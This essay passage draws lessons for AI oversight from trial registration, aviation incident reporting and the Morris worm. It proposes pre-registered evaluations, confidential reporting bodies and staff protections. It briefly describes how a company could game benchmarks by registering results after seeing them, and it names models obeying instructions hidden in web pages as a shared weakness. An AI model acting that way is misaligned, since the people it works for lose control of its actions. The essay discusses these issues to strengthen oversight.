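Each of the three reforms began with a small act that somebody else could check: naming an outcome, posting a form within ten days, or telling a company about a flaw before telling the public. None began with an appeal to care more. This is encouraging for AI, where cultural change looks difficult. Before testing a model, a company could announce which version it will test, which results it will publish and what score would stop the release. A rule requiring this would have made the Llama 4 episode much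 less likely.

But it is easier to cheat on registration in AI. A large heart trial takes years and costs millions, so researchers can't secretly run it first and register it afterwards. A company can run many benchmarks in an afternoon, look at the scores, and then register them as predictions. To prevent this, somebody else would have to hold the test, as NIST did in DARPA's contests.

AI also has no obvious equivalent of NASA to receive reports. California's attorney general is both enforcing the reporting law and suing OpenAI, so an AI company might reasonably distrust that office as pilots distrusted the FAA in 1975. A technical body with no power to punish, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, might be a better recipient if it could keep the reports confidential.

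Immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA offers it to individual pilots for honest mistakes, not to airlines for selling unsafe flights. An AI engineer has no licence to protect and usually has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so an equivalent protection would have to prevent companies from punishing staff who report mistakes. Immunity for companies would be much harder to justify, because it could protect one that had knowingly risked other people's safety.

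The reforms also depended on institutions with power over the people who had to change. Medical researchers need journals to publish their work, and pilots need regulators to license them. Machine learning conferences have similar power over academics, which NeurIPS used when it required impact statements, but a company can sell a model without publishing a paper. Governments and large customers have more influence over companies, though they may also want the product quickly.

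A warning is most useful when many people face the same danger. Every airline flying into Dulles flew the same landing approach, and thousands of computers ran the software that Morris exploited. AI models differ more from one another, and companies replace them often, so a report about one model's odd behaviour may soon be out of date. A report about a weakness that many models share, such as obeying instructions hidden in a web page, would stay useful longer.

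The Hugging Face break-in may be AI's equivalent of the Morris worm. Both came from inside the research community and reached other people's computers. OpenAI and California both began changing their rules within months of the break-in. The response to the worm also began quickly, with an emergency team in place within days, but the shared list of security flaws took another 11 years.
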